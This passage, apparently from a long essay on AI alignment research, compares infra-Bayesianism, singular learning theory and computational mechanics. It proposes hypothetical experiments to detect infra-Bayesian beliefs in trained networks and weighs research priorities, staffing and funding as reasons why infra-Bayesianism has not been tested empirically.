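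Shai and his coauthor Paul Riechers founded a research organization called Simplex to continue this work. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) addressed a mismatch between the theory and the architecture. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, whereas attention processes the earlier symbols in parallel. They modified the equations to account for this, derived what a single attention layer should compute, and found the predicted patterns inside trained networks.

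*Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), also from Simplex, studied data that combine several sources. A network could store one joint belief about all of them or a separate belief about each. With five sources of three hidden states each, the joint belief needs 242 dimensions and the separate beliefs need 10 in total. The networks learned separate beliefs when the sources were independent, and tended toward them early in training even when this made predictions less accurate. This resembles Kosoy's idea that learners benefit from a world made of separable parts, but Simplex could test its version on networks.

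The work on computational mechanics rules out the simplest version of the explanation based on objects. Researchers can measure a theory's objects in a network even if those objects are not properties of its weights, as long as they find a read-out, a procedure that connects the network's internal numbers or its behavior to the theory.

Computational mechanics had an advantage that IB lacks, however. Its ideal predictor and a transformer in training both try to predict the next symbol. To predict perfectly, a network has to distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures, so researchers had a theoretical reason to expect belief states before they looked for them. Developers usually train agents to earn a high average reward, which does not require planning for the worst case. An ordinary network might therefore contain no infradistribution, even if IB is a good theory of how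 an agent should behave.

The Simplex experiments also relied on artificial data, for which the researchers could calculate the ideal belief states. Nobody knows the ideal belief states for English text. A first test of infra-Bayesianism could likewise be limited to artificial data.

### How researchers could look for infra-Bayesian beliefs

A test would need a network trained on a task where caution improves performance. For example, researchers could train a small agent against an opponent that chooses the least favorable probabilities within fixed limits, then check whether the agent follows IB's decision rule on unfamiliar problems. Nobody appears to have done this, so the following tests are hypothetical.

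One test could use bets on an urn of red and black balls. The table shows what three agents would pay for a bet with a $100 prize. The first averages over the possible proportions, the second takes 20 percent off any bet on an urn with unknown proportions, and the third assumes the worst possible proportions.

| Bet | Average | Fixed discount | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, with exactly 50 percent red balls | $50 | $50 | $50 |
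| Red, with 40 to 60 percent red balls | $50 | $40 | $40 |
| Red, with 20 to 80 percent red balls | $50 | $40 | $20 |
| Either color, with 20 to 80 percent red balls | $100 | $80 | $100 |

The last two rows are the most informative. An agent that judges bets by their worst case should pay less as the limits get wider, but it should pay the full $100 for a bet that wins with either color. A network that simply pays less for bets on unfamiliar urns would fail at least one of these checks.

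The bets also have to vary for a mathematical reason. If an agent always bets on red, assuming that exactly 20 percent of the balls are red leads to the same choices as using the worst case. One well-chosen probability distribution can likewise explain cautious behavior in many games against an opponent. But, as in the Ellsberg paradox, no single distribution can make bets on red and on black worth $20 each.

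A harder test could examine the IB update. In the earlier example, the agent receives a prize of 1 if the event *L* does not happen and otherwise chooses between actions A and B. Researchers could vary the prize while keeping the probabilities and rewards for the two actions the same, and offer the choice only after *L* has happened, when the agent can no longer win the prize.

An ordinary Bayesian agent would ignore the lost prize, and so would an agent that applies Bayes' rule separately to each distribution. An infra-Bayesian agent that can choose at random would not. If the prize is *r*, it should choose action B when *r* is below 0.3 and action A when *r* is above 0.65. In between, it should choose action A with probability

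(*r* − 0.3) / 0.35.

With a prize of 0.475, for example, the network should choose each action half the time. This prediction is unusually precise, and few people would expect it without the theory. Any agent that sticks to the plan with the best worst case would show the same pattern, so a positive result would support the update rule but not the rest of infra-Bayesianism. Researchers would also have to test the network on prizes and rewards that were not used in training, since it might have memorized the right answers.

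Finally, researchers could look inside the network, as Shai and colleagues did, by calculating the infradistribution after each of many histories and fitting a probe to predict it from the network's activations. The most distinctive part of an infradistribution is the constant that IB adds to each distribution for rewards the agent can no longer receive. Two histories might leave the same future possibilities but different constants, and a network that represents infradistributions should have different activations for them.

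Such an experiment could count against the claim that capable agents in nonrealizable environments will have something like infra-Bayesian beliefs, but it could not refute IB's theorems, which follow from their assumptions. Suppose many networks learned to earn as much as the worst case allows, including in new problems, but ignored the lost prize and valued the bets like Bayesian agents. IB would then look like one way to design a robust agent but a poor description of the agents that training produces. A simpler robust method would weaken the case for IB as a design if it did as well on the problems where IB is supposed to have an advantage.

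Kosoy has not claimed that today's networks are infra-Bayesian, and if an experiment gave a negative result, she could reasonably reply that they are the wrong kind of agent. That reply would be more convincing if she or other theorists said beforehand which agents the theory should describe. If someone proved that any agent with low enough regret in a wide range of problems must distinguish the histories that IB distinguishes, researchers would have a reason to expect infradistributions in some networks, just as optimal prediction gave them a reason to expect belief states.

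### What Kosoy chose to work on

These tests would need only small networks, yet nobody has tried them. The 2026 simulation provides some evidence about why. Aryal and colleagues took its basic ingredients from posts that Appel and Kosoy had published in 2020, including the update rule and the result that lets a program store an infradistribution as a short list of points. Kairos and SPAR provided all the funding and logistical support, and the participants were newcomers working part-time. A simulation of this kind was therefore probably feasible several years earlier, and it came late partly because of what Kosoy and Appel chose to do.

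Kosoy's public invitations fit this explanation. She helped advertise for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism in March 2022 and for a mathematician in April, and announced a prize and a fast track into alignment research in September. None of the titles on her list of posts mentions a programmer or an experiment. MATS (formerly SERI MATS), the mentoring program behind the 2022 proposal, describes her project for trainees on its *Agent Foundations* page as an attempt to create a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power. One trainee expanded Kosoy's draft about a learning algorithm for repeated games into *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which is meant for people looking for a theoretical problem to work on.

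SPAR is a similar program, but its team had a different mentor and produced a working agent. The comparison suggests that the choice of task mattered, but the SPAR team also started later and could use Brittany Gelb's introductions from 2025, two of which it cites. Before then, a programmer who wanted to implement IB had to learn it from long and difficult posts. Kosoy seems to have recognized that problem early, since in 2022 she was already looking for someone to explain the theory.

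Kosoy's worry about publishing practical versions of IB may have discouraged some experiments, but it is a weak explanation for why there was no harmless simulation. The MATS team planned one in 2022, with her advice, and apparently got no further than a very simple example.

Priorities explain much less about why infra-Bayesianism (IB) has not been tested on trained networks. The SPAR team showed that a willing group of programmers was enough to build a simulated agent, but that agent has no neural network. To measure IB in a trained network, someone would also have to design a read-out and show that it detects what the theory describes.

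### What each group could afford

Kosoy posted a funding request on Manifund, a website for charitable projects, to employ a third researcher for about a year at her group, CORAL. She reported that the group, which consisted of her and Appel, had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. The request is undated, but by mid-March 2026 it had closed without raising any money.

The money CORAL had spent came from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI. Some of it went directly to Kosoy. In the donor guide *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes CORAL as a project that MIRI used to fund and that now has to support itself. He recommends continuing the work "even if the progress isn't what one might hope", but adds that he has not had time to examine the theory closely.

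Timaeus started with less money. Four months after its launch, it was paying well below the usual rates for AI safety research and had enough money to last until October 2024. Its situation then improved quickly, and in early 2025 it planned to expand to as many as 12 people.

| | Timaeus | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and other staff | 4 in October 2023, 8 in early 2025 | 2 |
| Money | $145,000 at the start, about $2.5 million for 2025 | about $400,000 spent in one year |
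| Money per person | about $36,000 at the start, about $310,000 in 2025 | about $200,000 |
| Public software | a Python package for SLT measurements | none found |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because Timaeus reports the money it had available, while CORAL reports the money it spent. Timaeus also needs money for computing. If Timaeus had grown to 12 people on the same budget, it would have had about $210,000 per person, close to CORAL's figure. The clearest difference between the two in 2025 was therefore the number of people.

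Timaeus and CORAL got some of their money from the same funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $276,000 for Timaeus and $140,000 for CORAL. But $206,000 of the amount for Timaeus was a matching pledge, which it could claim only by raising money from other donors. Excluding the pledge, Timaeus was recommended $70,000, half as much as CORAL. Organizations that accepted matching pledges also got a boost in the evaluation, so Timaeus's larger total does not show that the evaluators preferred experiments. In the same round, the fund recommended $593,000 for the research program of Sam Eisenstat, another theorist of agency.

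### Whether money caused the results or followed them

SLT's first results came before most of its funding. The estimator is older than Timaeus, and the study of small transformers appeared while Timaeus was still paying low salaries. Timaeus's budget grew substantially after these papers, and the $160 million commitment to Resolution came later still.

The $145,000 does not include the University of Melbourne's support for the early work. Murfet had a post there and several of the researchers were his students, so the university was supporting part of the program before any donor to Timaeus was. Kosoy has some academic support too. According to her author page, she is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, and her doctoral research is the same as her work for CORAL. A doctorate in learning theory gives her a good reason to prove theorems, but probably less reason to run experiments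 on networks.

Money mattered more once SLT researchers moved to larger models. Computing the susceptibilities in *Patterning in Practice* took about 2,000 hours on expensive processors, which a group with $145,000 for four people could hardly have afforded. Early results probably helped Timaeus raise money, which then paid for larger experiments. The dates fit that sequence, but donors have not published enough detail about their reasons for giving to confirm it.

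A shortage of money is a less convincing explanation for IB's lack of experiments. CORAL's annual spending was well above Timaeus's initial budget, and small networks are cheap to train. According to the Manifund request, Kosoy planned to use more money to train the new researcher and write papers with them in the group's existing areas of work, which would probably have produced more theory.

Funders can also favor a particular kind of work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program listed Kosoy's project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", among those developing its mathematical foundations. ARIA wanted formal languages in which people and AI systems could describe the world and state safety requirements, and it expected the definition of these languages to be about as long as a dissertation. It now lists the project as closed. ARIA's support suited Kosoy's priorities but gave her no particular reason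 to study trained networks.

Still, having so few people probably limited her choices. In 2023, she wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that progress had been good for the hours invested, and that she planned to put considerable effort into recruiting more researchers. She also told Petillo that she wanted an experimental group. By the time of the Manifund request, the group still had only two people. If one of them had spent a year on experiments, the group would have lost half its work on theory.

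### How the explanations affect one another

Kosoy's priorities shaped the mathematical objects of IB from the beginning. She wanted guarantees for agents of any kind in a world too complex for them to describe, so she needed a way to represent incomplete knowledge, which infradistributions provide. That purpose did not require infradistributions to be easy to find in a network. Lau and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to compare trained networks, so they made Watanabe's coefficient local.

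The objects each program studied then affected who could contribute. Within four months of launching, Timaeus released its methods as a Python package, devinterp, with documentation and introductory notebooks. With it, someone who could program but did not know algebraic geometry could start measuring networks. By then the group and its collaborators had given talks at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Even critics could contribute, as Vaintrob did when he used the LLC estimator in his own research.

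IB offered fewer ways to take part, because most of its open problems required someone who could prove original theorems. Such people are rare, and those Kosoy found were likely to produce more theory. The SPAR team's public code now gives programmers somewhere to start, but it handles only small problems with a few possible outcomes and would not help someone who wanted to examine a trained network.

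The evidence suggests that the program's priorities, along with the difficulty of the early literature, best explain why IB was not simulated until 2026. The lack of a read-out best explains why nobody has measured IB in a neural network, but that lack is also partly a result of priorities, because there is no sign that anyone in the program has tried to develop one. A shortage of people and money made it harder for the IB program to do both theory and experiments, while success with experiments helped SLT grow.

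The example of computational mechanics suggests that this could change without a large budget. It also shows the value of having someone look for connections between a theory and real networks. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, whose question to Murfet helped bring SLT into alignment research, also co-wrote the 2024 paper on belief states with four others. IB does not seem to have had anyone looking for such connections.

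Resolution may soon provide a better test of these explanations. It has far more money than CORAL, its researchers know how to measure networks, and its founders are interested in applying ideas from agent foundations to language models. If they look for infra-Bayesian beliefs in networks and find them, the main obstacles were probably priorities and resources. If they try seriously and still find no workable way to read out such beliefs, the explanation based on the theory's objects will look much stronger.
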